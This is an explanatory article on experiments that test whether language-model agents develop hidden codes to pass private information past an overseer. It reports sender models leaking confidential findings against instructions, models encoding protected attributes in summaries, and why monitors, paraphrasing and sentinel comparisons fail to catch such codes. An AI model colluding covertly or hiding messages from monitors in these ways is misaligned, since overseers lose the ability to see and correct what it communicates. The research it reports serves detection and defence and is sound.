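# Sender-receiver-overseer experiments and the conditions under which language models develop hidden signals

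## What is a sender-receiver-overseer experiment?

A sender-receiver-overseer experiment is a controlled test of whether two AI agents will covertly pass information to each other while a third party watches their messages. The sender observes a private fact, called the payload, and writes a message. The receiver reads the message and acts on it. The overseer inspects the messages and may penalise, block or rewrite them. An overseer that only reads and judges is called a monitor. Hidden signalling occurs when a message carries the payload to the receiver but looks to the overseer like ordinary discussion of the task.

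Recent experiments mostly put large language models in these roles, because they now work together on behalf of people who do not fully trust one another. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that coordinate a military evacuation. One holds classified intelligence about enemy positions that the other, which plans the routes, is not cleared to see. Both earn their reward when everybody gets home, so disclosing the intelligence is a shortcut to their shared goal. Secretly disclosing it would be collusion, which is covert coordination by two or more agents against the interests or rules of another party.

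### One round, step by step

Dineen and colleagues ran a game that has all the parts of such an experiment. The sender works for a security provider and the receiver for a separate customer. Both see the same public report on a security incident. At the start of each round, the computer randomly picks one of four network connections to be the malicious one, and only the sender learns which. The sender then writes a short summary of the public report, under instructions to keep the finding confidential and to include only what the report supports.

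The overseer, which in this experiment is a separate model, then sees only the report and the proposed summary. It is instructed to block unsupported content and apparent disclosure, including coded messages. If the summary passes, the receiver reads it and blocks one of the four connections. The team scores if that connection was the malicious one. Both agents learn whether they scored, which is one bit of information, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver blocked. After a wrong guess, the receiver does not learn the right answer. Each agent adds the round to its own history, and the next round begins with a new draw.

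A receiver that ignored the summaries would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy well above this chance level means that the payload is reaching the receiver somehow. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, as sender, receiver and monitor, accuracy over ten games rose from chance before play to 98.8% after 60 rounds, and the monitor approved all the final summaries. The sender had orders to withhold the finding, but the team could score reliably only if the receiver recovered it.

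### Lewis's signalling game and Simmons's prisoners

The sender and the receiver come from philosophy. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis used a simple game to explain how signs can have settled meanings without anyone having met to agree on them. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) illustrates the game with Paul Revere's lanterns. The sexton of a Boston church, who is the sender, can see whether the British are coming by land or by sea. Revere, the receiver, sees only the church tower, but only he can organise the defence. The sexton has a rule for which sign to show in each state (one lantern for land, two for sea), and Revere has a rule for which act to take on seeing each sign. Both gain if the act fits the state. Once the two rules match, they form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither man can do better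 by changing only his own rule.

One lantern for sea and two for land would have worked just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Lewis's conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems, which persist because nobody has a reason to deviate while the others conform. In hidden signalling, four payloads and four messages allow 24 one-to-one codes that work equally well for the pair, so an overseer who reads the messages without knowing the payloads has no direct way to tell which code is in use.

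A shared reward does not guarantee that a code will arise. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes equilibria in which the receiver learns little or nothing from the signals. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends the same signal whatever it observes, the receiver picks the act that suits the most probable state, and neither gains by changing alone. In a partial pooling equilibrium, the sender separates some states and lumps others together. If there are three equally likely states and the sender lumps two of them, the receiver is right two times in three, compared with one in three for a blind guess, and the pair can stay there indefinitely. According to Skyrms, simple models of evolution and learning nearly always reach a perfect code when there are two equally probable states. With unequal probabilities, or with three states,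 some of them get stuck before reaching one. So if the receiver still performs at chance when an experiment ends, the models may have had nothing to gain from a code, or they may have failed to find one.

Lewis assumed rational players who know a lot about each other. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that the game needs much less, because natural selection, trial-and-error learning and imitation of successful players can each stabilise a code. A working code between two language models therefore doesn't by itself prove that either model planned it.

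Machine-learning researchers have been running Lewis's game with neural networks since about 2016, often in a variant called the referential game. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) describes a basic version in which both players see two images, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, the receiver picks an image, and both get 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) stresses that the symbols mean nothing at first and acquire a use only through repeated trials. Language models' messages, by contrast, already mean something in English, so a payload has to be encoded in the choices this meaning leaves open.

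The idea of an overseer comes from cryptography. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem, in which two accomplices in widely separated cells want to coordinate an escape. All their letters go through the warden, who passes them on only if he can read everything in them and finds it harmless. The prisoners accept these terms because they otherwise couldn't communicate at all, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look innocent. The warden also hopes to slip in forged or altered letters, which puts him in roughly the same position as an overseer that rewrites messages between language models.

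### The covert referential game

With a warden in the middle of Lewis's game, the pair has to converge on a convention using only messages that the warden lets through. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, formalises this as the covert referential game. The sender $A$ observes a public context $x$ and a payload $y$ that only it can see. It may also hold a shared resource $\kappa_A$, such as a key, a convention or a private instruction, which the overseer lacks. Its policy $\pi_A$ gives the probability of each message in the light of all this, and it draws a message $z$:

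$$z \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid x, y, \kappa_A)$$

The overseer reads $z$. The receiver $L$ then draws an action $a$ from its own policy:

$$a \sim \pi_L(\cdot \mid x, z, \kappa_L)$$

The payload $y$ is missing from the second line, so it can influence the action only through the message. The intended partner holds the same resource as the sender ($\kappa_L = \kappa_A$), while an uninvolved agent in the same position holds none. Denamganaï uses this difference to test for codes. The pair receives a reward for the ordinary task and for an action that fits the payload, and a penalty if the overseer flags the exchange.

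In Denamganaï's own instance, three sellers and three buyers trade in a simulated market for ten hours. The public context is the trading history. The payload is the move that one seller signals another to make in the coming hour, either keeping or lowering its asking price. The message is a short remark about the market that every seller can read. The shared resource is a private instruction that links a feature of the remark's wording to one of the two moves.

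The incident game of Dineen and colleagues fits the same definition, except that the shared resource is empty at the start, with no key or codebook. Each agent instead builds up its own history of experience in the game. When the experimenters gave the receiver the same final summaries without its history, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 26.2%, which is about chance. By the end of the game, the receiver needed its history to decode the summaries, much as it would need a key to decode a conventional cipher. The penalty is also milder than the definition suggests, since a blocked summary is not delivered and counts as a failure, but brings no further penalty.

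### Codes, leaks and shared incentives

Claims about secret communication between models can refer to quite different things, and it helps to separate four of them.

An instructed code is one that the experimenter supplies or tells the agents to invent. Denamganaï's market uses such a code, and in a calibration run the receiver followed it in 35 of 36 hours. In a later condition, the literal meaning of the sender's remark sometimes contradicted the code, and the receiver followed the code in only 25 of those 44 contradictory hours. The sender's remarks were scripted, so the experiment shows that a model can act on a code it is given. Denamganaï notes that whether a model would invent one is a separate question.

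An emergent code is one that nobody supplied or asked for and that arose because it raised the reward. The code in the incident game is one example. Dineen and colleagues also ran a simpler version without a monitor, in which the sender chose among four ready-made summaries of an inspection report. They told the agents to maximise the team's score but not how it was calculated, and gave them no mapping from summaries to payloads. After 24 rounds, pairs of Sol models recovered the payload 95% of the time, and six of the nine model pairings finished above chance. Some agreements, however, are neither instructed nor strictly emergent. When the experimenters separately asked Sol senders and receivers to match four weather sentences to four values, both favoured the same order before receiving any reward.

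Messages can also carry the payload without any receiver making use of it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith imagine animals that call louder the more agitated they are, among listeners that attend only to whether there is a call at all. The loudness is informative and has no effect. Dineen and colleagues give this kind of leak an exact measure. Let $K$ be the number of equally likely payloads $s$, and let $q^S(m \mid s, H^S)$ be the probability that a sender with history $H^S$ writes message $m$ when the payload is $s$. An ideal reader who knew the sender's habits perfectly would be right with probability

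$$V = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{m} \max_{s} \; q^S(m \mid s, H^S)$$

The actual pair has an expected accuracy $J$, which can never exceed $V$. If a sender always uses a different sentence for each of four payloads while the receiver guesses at random, $V$ is 1 and $J$ is 0.25. A similar gap appeared early in the summary-choosing game. The experimenters fitted a decoder to later messages and their true payloads, and it decoded the round-four messages more accurately than the receiver had. An eavesdropper would not have had those payloads, so the result does not show that one could have done the same. It does mean that a receiver's failure to decode messages is poor evidence that nobody else can.

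Finally, agents can coordinate because their rewards are aligned, with no code in their messages. In one of Denamganaï's conditions, two sellers learn that their companies have a private agreement and that their bonus depends on their combined profit, while the remarks they exchange stay neutral. He also cites work by Sara Fish and colleagues in which language-model pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level. Such coordination may be collusion and may do as much harm as a code would, but an overseer who only inspects messages will not find it. A rise in the pair's joint profit does not show that they have a hidden signal.

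### Two ways of learning

In gradient-based reinforcement learning, reward changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. After some rounds of play, an algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight would have affected the reward and shifts the weights in the direction that raises it. If the sender wrote a certain message for payload 2 and the receiver answered correctly, the update makes the sender more likely to write that message for payload 2 and the receiver more likely to read it that way again. Boldt and Mortensen note that messages consist of discrete symbols and that a gradient cannot pass straight through a discrete choice, so experimenters usually need an extra technique to train the sender. A common one is REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of an output according to the reward that followed it. What the pair learns stays in the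 weights after the conversation ends.

In-context reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior by adding past outcomes to its prompt, without changing its weights. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learning happens in the forward pass, the computation that produces the model's output, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a computationally intensive backward pass to update the network. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the policy in round $t$ as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the task description and $C_t$ for a record of earlier attempts and their rewards. Since $\theta$ does not change between rounds, any improvement has to come from the growing record, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) points out. Under the definition in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*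 (2026), the model must use the record to infer the hidden structure of the task and to choose better afterwards, so a long prompt alone is not sufficient.

Experimenters also have to decide what to include in each model's record of past rounds. In the summary-choosing game, the sender's record lists each round's payload, message and success bit, while the receiver's lists the message, its own guess and the success bit. Yohan Mathew and colleagues used a different method in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025), an earlier and much-cited experiment on collusion between language models. Dineen and colleagues, describing it second-hand, say that separate learner models read batches of labelled outcomes and rewrote the instructions of the acting models, whose weights stayed frozen. The experiment also used gradient updates. Researchers disagree about how well "reinforcement" describes learning from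 feedback in context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* argues that the most direct form, which puts raw attempts and rewards into the prompt, is closer to learning from examples.

### What the experimenters vary

Four design choices recur across these experiments: the reward, how the models learn, how closely the sender and receiver are related, and the overseer. The incident game and the market with the instructed code differ from each other in all four.

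| Design choice | Incident game (Dineen and colleagues) | Market with a code (Denamganaï) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Team scores when the receiver blocks the malicious connection | Bonus depends on the two sellers' combined profit |
| Learning | In context, from two separate histories | None needed: the code is in the private instructions |
| Kinship | Receiver always Sol; sender one of five models, Sol included | All agents run on the same model, with the sender's remarks scripted |
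| Overseer | Reads each summary before delivery and can block it | Reads a market's messages and judges whether there is collusion |

The reward determines whether the models gain from using a hidden signal and how heavily they are penalized if it is caught. The learning method determines whether a code can be stored in the weights or in the prompt. Kinship, meaning whether the sender and receiver are copies of one model, related models or unrelated models, may affect how much the pair agrees on before the first message. Overseers range from those that only read messages to those that rewrite every message in different words, and it matters whether the overseer is present from the first round or is added once a code is in place. Published experiments tend to differ in several of these respects at once, so when a code appears in one experiment but not in another, the difference can rarely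 be traced to a single cause. Comparisons are more useful within one experiment, where the researchers change one condition and hold the rest fixed.

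## How can an experimenter tell that a hidden code exists?

A receiver can find the payload more often than chance without a hidden code. It may have been lucky over a short run, it may have worked out the payload from something other than the message, or the message may have disclosed the payload openly. A low score is also ambiguous. The sender may have put nothing in its messages, the receiver may have failed to read what was there, or the messages may not have arrived. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the sender in the incident game, final accuracy was 3.8%, compared with a chance level of 25%, because only one in ten of its final summaries passed the checks.

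Luck is the easiest of these to rule out. After the last round of the incident game, Dineen and colleagues gave each pair 16 more rounds and kept these rounds out of both agents' histories, so that the agents couldn't learn from the test. Guessing gets four of the 16 right on average. Because the experimenters tested ten games for each sender, they also corrected for the chance that one of the ten would do well by accident. With that correction, a game needs at least ten right answers to count as above chance, which guessing would produce about once in 600 games.

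### How much the messages give away

The ideal reader's accuracy, $V$, depends only on the sender's habits. The pair's own accuracy, $J$, also depends on how the receiver reads. Let $q^R(s \mid m, H^R)$ be the probability that a receiver with history $H^R$ guesses payload $s$ when it reads message $m$. Then

$$J = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{s} \sum_{m} q^S(m \mid s, H^S)\, q^R(s \mid m, H^R)$$

For each payload and message, the formula multiplies the probability that the sender writes the message by the probability that the receiver reads it correctly, then adds up the products and divides by the number of payloads. The receiver's guess probabilities for any one message add up to one, so that message's contribution to the sum is a weighted average of the sender's probabilities $q^S(m \mid s, H^S)$. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, and $V$ uses the largest of these probabilities for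 every message, so $J$ never exceeds $V$.

In the earlier example of a sender with four distinct messages and a receiver that guesses, the largest probability for each message is 1, so the sum is 4 and $V = 4/4 = 1$, while $J$ is 0.25. Suppose instead that the sender has only two messages, one for payloads 0 and 1 and the other for payloads 2 and 3. The sum then has two terms of 1, and $V = 2/4 = 0.5$. No receiver can do better, because both payloads in each pair produce the same message.

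A pair that scores 50% might therefore have a sender that uses only two messages and a receiver that already makes the best of them. Or the sender might use four distinct messages, and the receiver might understand two of them but mix up the other two. Practice in reading the messages would help the receiver only in the second case.

$J$ can even be zero while $V$ is 1, if the receiver consistently matches each message to the wrong payload. Dineen and colleagues deliberately produced this case by fixing the sender to a code of weather sentences that contradicted the order the receiver tended to expect. A fresh receiver got every payload wrong. In a four-way choice, a score of 0% shows the message's influence as clearly as a score of 100%.

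Calculating $V$ exactly requires the probability of every message the sender might write, which experimenters rarely have. In the summary-choosing game, Dineen and colleagues got a lower bound on $V - J$ from the decoder they had fitted to later messages. At round four, the decoder outperformed the receivers by 9.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 17.7). No fixed way of reading the messages can exceed $V$ on average, so $V$ was higher than $J$ by at least about that much. Most of the decoder's advantage came from nine games that later ended with perfect accuracy, which suggests that those senders had become consistent before their receivers learned to read their messages.

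They also built a decoder that used only the receiver's record of its own successful guesses, without access to the true payloads. In games with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, it decoded 61.3% of the final messages, compared with 64.7% for the receiver. An overseer with a copy of the receiver's history could apparently have read this code almost as well as the receiver.

### Changing the message or the history

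An experimenter can find out what a receiver is responding to by changing one thing and rerunning its decisions. Dineen and colleagues did this in three ways in the incident game.

One test replaced every summary with the same standard reply for all four payloads. A constant message cannot carry the payload, so if accuracy had stayed high, the receiver would have been getting the payload some other way, such as through a flaw in the software. With Sol as the sender, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 27.5%.

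They also swapped in a summary that the same sender had written for a different payload. This test is more demanding because it predicts a particular wrong answer. A receiver that was reading a code should name the replacement's payload, whereas one that was just confused by the altered message would make various mistakes. Sol named the replacement's payload in all 160 decisions. The test also works on a less reliable code. In the summary-choosing game with a Sonnet sender and a Sol receiver, 581 swaps changed the sentence, and the receiver chose the replacement's payload in 74.0% of those cases and the true payload in 7.9%.

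Removing the receiver's history shows whether the code depends on what the receiver learned during play. The code did depend on this when Sol was the sender, but not in every game. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, got its payload through in three of its ten games as sender, and in one of these the receiver still identified 13 of 16 payloads with no history at all. The messages in that game certainly leaked the payload, but high accuracy without a history can result either from open disclosure or from expectations the two models shared from the start about which message goes with which payload.

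These tests don't show whether the messages look innocent. Dineen and colleagues therefore reviewed the 320 final summaries written by Sol and by Terra, another OpenAI model that succeeded as a sender. They excluded summaries that made claims beyond the public report or recognisably spelled out the answer. For the remaining 228, the receiver found the payload 220 times with its history and 63 times, close to chance, without it. The experimenters decided which summaries to exclude after the fact, but a few careless disclosures can't easily explain the high scores.

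### Checking the sender and the receiver separately

An experimenter who knows the sender's rule can check the message without asking the receiver. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) call this approach rolewise decomposition. They gave a sender an everyday request to answer, a short private message to hide in the answer, and a rule for encoding it. The receiver got the answer and the same rule. A separate program, the verifier, used fixed procedures to try to reconstruct the private message from the text. Because the researchers supplied the codes, the experiment tests how to measure hidden messages and doesn't show whether models would invent such codes themselves.

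Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 7,200 texts under six rules. In 168 of the texts, the verifier reconstructed a message that the receiver had missed. An experimenter who counted only the receiver's correct answers could not have distinguished these texts from ones in which the sender had hidden nothing.

The verifier can also miss a code, because it rules out only the encodings its procedures test for. The receivers recovered 4,821 messages, and for 946 of these the verifier found no encoding and the message did not appear openly in the text. Tailor and colleagues treat these cases as unresolved because the senders may have used other patterns. When the team inspected the texts, they found patterns that the rules had not prescribed, and new procedures for these patterns reconstructed the message in 706 texts. The additions raised Gemini's share of verified encodings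 from 42.8% to 71.0%, which moved it from last to first among the three models, although the texts were the same. Procedures designed after looking at the data can find patterns that arose by accident, so the team also tested them on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated private messages and found no matches.

Whether a message is recovered also depends on which model reads the text. From the same 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku one. Much of the difficulty was in extracting the hidden symbols. In a set of 72 texts, GPT-5.4 mini reconstructed 29 messages from symbols it had extracted itself, and all 72 when the experimenters supplied the correct symbols. An overseer that lowers a receiver's score may therefore have made the hidden message harder to extract without removing it from the text.

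Tailor and colleagues then edited texts that Gemini had decoded correctly. When they replaced the whole hidden message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text. When they changed a single character of the hidden message, Gemini returned the original in 44 of 58 cases, the edited version in four and something else in ten. For example, it still answered "media molds us" after an edit to "meeia molds us", but it followed a change from "virtual care here" to "virtual case here". Gemini may be correcting apparent misspellings, in which case part of a "recovered" message comes from its knowledge of English. The incident game is less exposed to this problem because its payloads are random, so none is more plausible than another. These results are for Gemini as the receiver, and the team ran only smaller versions of the test with the other two models.

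### The steganographic gap

All the tests so far require knowing the payloads or the encoding rules. An overseer of working agents usually knows neither, and the traditional alternative is to compare suspicious messages with innocent ones. Denamganaï derives a limit on how well this can work. Suppose the overseer sees one coded and one innocent message and has to say which is which. If the two kinds of message differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the overseer's chance of being right is at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. This limit is 60% for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 50% for a code that leaves the distribution of messages unchanged. With language models, there is also no agreed collection of innocent text for comparison.

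Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking at what readers can do with a message. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt a task chosen by the overseer, once with the message $Z$ and once without it. Let $U_{\text{rec}}(Z)$ be the best average score the receiver can reach with the message and $U_{\text{rec}}(\varnothing)$ the best it can reach without. The usable information in the message is the difference:

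$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(\varnothing)$$

The sentinel's usable information $I_{\text{sen}}$ has the same definition. The steganographic gap is the receiver's advantage, and dividing it by $I_{\text{rec}}$ gives a normalised version with a maximum of 1:

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \widetilde{\Delta}_{\text{steg}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

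If a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The normalised gap is 0.75, which means that three quarters of the benefit was available only to the receiver.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a puzzle in which a model tracks a coin through a series of flips. The model writes out its reasoning and then uses it to answer, so it is both sender and receiver. They used reinforcement learning to train one version to reason in plain words, one to use two codewords and one to use four. With the plain-word model as sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the four-codeword model was the receiver and 0.70 when the two-codeword model was the receiver. The gap was about zero when receiver and sentinel were identical.

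The gap was only 0.29 when the two-codeword model was the sentinel for the four-codeword model, compared with 0.70 when the plain model was the sentinel. Both sentinels lacked two of the receiver's codewords, so the number of unknown codewords is a poor guide to how much a sentinel will miss. Because the experimenters had trained the codewords in, these results show that the measure responds to a known code, but not that a model would develop one unprompted.

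The gap is measured relative to a sentinel, so a positive value can also mean that the sentinel is the weaker reader. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of different ability and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the capable ones. When they made the sentinel reason for longer in their coin-flip test, it worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank. The overseer also has to choose a task on which the hidden information makes a difference. Even then, a receiver could escape notice by deliberately doing badly on that task or by acting on the information only after the test.

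The gap also doesn't detect codes that anyone can read. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used its own summaries to decide on them. In the training data, nationality determined the decision. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for a negative tone about English applicants and a positive tone about Welsh ones, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. Given the summaries, the trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted the decisions with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. $V$ measures only how well an ideal reader could do, so it would count such a signal whether or not outsiders can read it.

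### Partner-Outsider Positive Listening

The steganographic gap measures what readers can extract when someone sets them a task. Denamganaï's measure, Partner-Outsider Positive Listening, instead tracks what they do in the task they already have. It assumes that a partner who knows a code should react to the exact wording of a message, while an outsider in the same position should react only to its meaning. The outsider is a fresh copy of the receiver's model that gets the receiver's role and the public history, but not the receiver's private instructions or notes.

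The overseer takes a prompt from the log, replaces the sender's message $z_t$ with a paraphrase $\Pi(z_t)$ that keeps the meaning, and asks the model to act again. For a listener $L$, the sensitivity to wording is the average change in its actions:

$$PL_{\Pi}(L) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_L(\cdot \mid x_t, z_t, \kappa_L),\; \pi_L(\cdot \mid x_t, \Pi(z_t), \kappa_L)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over turns, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If a seller lowers its price 80% of the time after the original and 60% of the time after the paraphrase, and otherwise holds it, the distance is 0.2. The measure subtracts the outsider's sensitivity from the partner's:

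$$\Delta_{PL} = PL_{\Pi}(\text{partner}) - PL_{\Pi}(\text{outsider})$$

The overseer estimates these probabilities from only a few replies, so two samples differ a little even when nothing has changed. This alone would make an agent with erratic replies look sensitive to wording. Denamganaï therefore sampled each listener twice on the unaltered message and subtracted the difference between the two samples.

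He tested the measure in the simulated market under five conditions, with ten markets in each, and replayed 40 trading hours per condition. For comparison, he asked Claude Haiku 5.5 whether each market contained collusion. This monitor read either the signalling seller's messages alone or all the sellers' messages. The last two rows of the table come from the same ten markets.

| Condition | Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (95% interval) | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all messages |
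|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral remarks | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, in agreement | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, in conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

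The measure is large wherever there is a code and near zero elsewhere. The monitor did not help detect the code. It never reported collusion when it read one seller's remarks, and when it read all the sellers' remarks, it flagged nine of the ten markets without collusion. The other sellers, whose messages were unscripted, often talked openly about minimum prices. The monitor flagged the fewest markets in the condition where the code was the only covert signal, and it never identified the two colluding sellers.

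A value near zero would mean little if the outsider ignored the messages. To check this, Denamganaï took cases where the sender stated its intention in plain words and compared the outsider's actions with its average behaviour across other messages the sender might have sent. The difference was small (0.052), but its interval excluded zero, so the content of the messages had some effect on the outsider's actions.

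These results come from one model in one environment, with a supplied code, a scripted sender and a code feature that paraphrasing reliably removes. They show that the measure can detect a code that a receiver follows when conditions favour detection. A code that emerged through play could be harder to catch. The test edits only the latest message, so it could miss a convention that depends on earlier ones. Because the outsider is a copy of the receiver's model, it may already share a convention stored in the weights, which would shrink the difference.

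### Codes carried by meaning

A sender can also signal through what it chooses to mention. Suppose a seller mentions demand when its partner should hold the price, and supply when the partner should lower it. A faithful paraphrase keeps the topic, so the partner acts the same way. The outsider's behaviour doesn't change either, so Partner-Outsider Positive Listening is zero however closely the pair is coordinating. Denamganaï proves that the measure is zero whenever both listeners respond only to a message's meaning and the paraphrase preserves that meaning perfectly.

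Anwar and colleagues found the same limit with real paraphrasers. They trained models to encode an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six different ways, two of which relied on meaning. Before any paraphrasing, the models decoded all six perfectly. A gentle paraphraser left accuracy on both meaning-based codes at 100%, and a more aggressive one left it at 95% and 100%.

The gentle paraphraser also left accuracy at 84% or more on three of the four codes carried by wording or format, so a test based on rewording can underestimate those as well. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted these codes more, but a model comparing the texts classified 16% of the summaries as having degraded content. A change in meaning can alter the receiver's behaviour even without a code, which Denamganaï warns could produce a false positive.

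According to Anwar and colleagues, the steganographic gap can detect all six codes. It compares two readers of the original text, so it doesn't need a paraphraser, but it does need a sentinel that cannot read the code on its own. The swap test of Dineen and colleagues can also catch a code carried by meaning, because it replaces the message's wording and content together. However, the experimenter must know which payload each message was written for, and outside an experiment usually only the sender knows this.

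## When does the reward make a hidden signal worth sending?

A pair of agents that learns from reward will keep using a hidden code only if the code brings more reward than an ordinary message would. Whether it does depends largely on how experimenters design the reward. They have rewarded pairs for conveying the payload, for secrecy, or for doing an ordinary task, and the conclusions we can draw from a code depend on which of these rewards the pair learned from.

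### Payload, difference and task rewards

Under a payload reward, the pair scores when the receiver recovers the payload. The incident game uses this kind of reward, although it looks like a job with its own purpose. The correct connection to block is the payload, which is drawn at random, so an honest summary of the public report cannot help the receiver.

A difference reward equals the receiver's success minus the overseer's. Suppose both guess which of $K$ equally likely payloads the sender has seen. If the message is uninformative, each is right with probability $1/K$, and the average reward is zero. If the sender names the payload openly, both are always right, and the reward is again zero. If the sender uses a code that the receiver reads perfectly and the overseer cannot read at all, the average reward is $1 - 1/K$, or 0.75 with four payloads. This reward has the same form as the steganographic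 gap of Anwar and colleagues, so experimenters who use it to train a model's weights are directly maximising a measure of hidden signalling.

A task reward pays only for doing some task well, and its definition doesn't refer to the payload. Knowing the payload happens to help, and the pair pays a penalty if the overseer catches it passing the payload on. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, set out when such a reward favours secrecy. They divide an agent's objective into a primary goal $g$, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and further conditions $h$, such as not committing fraud. Secret collusion pays best if

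$$g_{\text{secret}} = g_{\text{open}} > g_{\text{honest}} \quad \text{and} \quad h_{\text{secret}} = h_{\text{honest}} > h_{\text{open}}$$

Secret collusion then scores as well as open collusion on the goal and as well as honest behaviour on the conditions, so it has the highest total. Motwani and colleagues also rank honest behaviour above open collusion, which requires assuming that the penalty outweighs the gain from colluding. They also assume that the overseer never catches secret collusion, though real codes will not always escape detection.

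Only a task reward tests whether hiding arises as a means to something else. Anwar and colleagues point out that people usually hide messages to serve another goal, as Simmons's prisoners do when they hide their plan to escape. A payload or difference reward makes hidden communication the goal. If a code develops, it shows that the pair can build one under that overseer, but not that they would do so in pursuit of another goal. The incident game does test whether a reward can override an instruction to keep a finding confidential, which is also important.

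A task reward differs from the other two in that the pair has to discover that the payload is useful and that it can avoid the penalty while still sending the payload. The experimenter still builds in the incentive, by choosing a task that the payload helps with and penalising open disclosure, and a perfect code can be the best strategy under all three rewards.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tried a task reward on a single model that is both sender and receiver of its own written reasoning. The reward was

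$$r = r_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{CoT}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the score for a correct answer and $p_{\text{CoT}}$ is a penalty for using forbidden words in the reasoning. They expect the penalty alone to produce useless reasoning, because a model can avoid every forbidden word by writing nothing. With the task score alone, the model has no reason to hide anything. The two together make it worthwhile to keep the information and drop the words.

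In successful runs on a coin-tracking puzzle, a small model learned to do this with substitutes it had not been given. It also relied on them, and when the experimenters forced a fixed substitute into the start of the reasoning, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) note in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that the overseer was only a list of forbidden strings and that the reasoning stayed legible.

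Schulz and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward on the same problem. A model had to solve a packing puzzle openly while carrying out a hidden nine-step calculation, and its prompt supplied a code for recording the steps in the puzzle answer. A model with 35 billion parameters reached perfect encoding within about twenty training steps when it was rewarded for each correctly encoded step, but stayed at chance when it was rewarded only for the final result of the calculation. With the final-result reward, a model with 397 billion parameters got every result right by training step 30, and its encoding also became perfect, although it was not rewarded for encoding.

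This result shows that a model can adopt a code purely because it helps with something else. It also suggests that experiments with payload rewards overstate how readily a less capable model would do so. It doesn't show that two agents would invent a code, because the code was in the prompt and one model played both roles.

### Screening job applicants

In candidate screening, the sender reads a job application and writes a summary, and the receiver accepts or rejects the applicant after reading only the summary. Each application has a label in the training data that gives the correct decision for scoring purposes, and the pair earns the task reward when the receiver's decision matches it. The labels follow a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex or ethnic origin, that the sender may not mention. The overseer reads the summaries and penalises the pair if it detects the attribute.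 The attribute is the payload, but conveying it earns no reward in itself.

Proposed hiring systems already divide the work between agents. In *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025), an evaluator agent scores an application, and a summariser agent then uses the scores to write feedback. In the experiment, the summary comes first and the decision depends on it. The loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues is closer in subject, but it rewarded the signal itself.

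In an early experiment, Motwani and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on past hiring decisions in which every applicant from a certain university had received the same verdict. One copy then read two applicants' academic records, and the other read their work histories. The copies exchanged messages and each voted for an applicant, and both lost reward if their votes differed. Only the academic records listed the applicants' universities, and without an overseer, the copy that read them conveyed this information indirectly.

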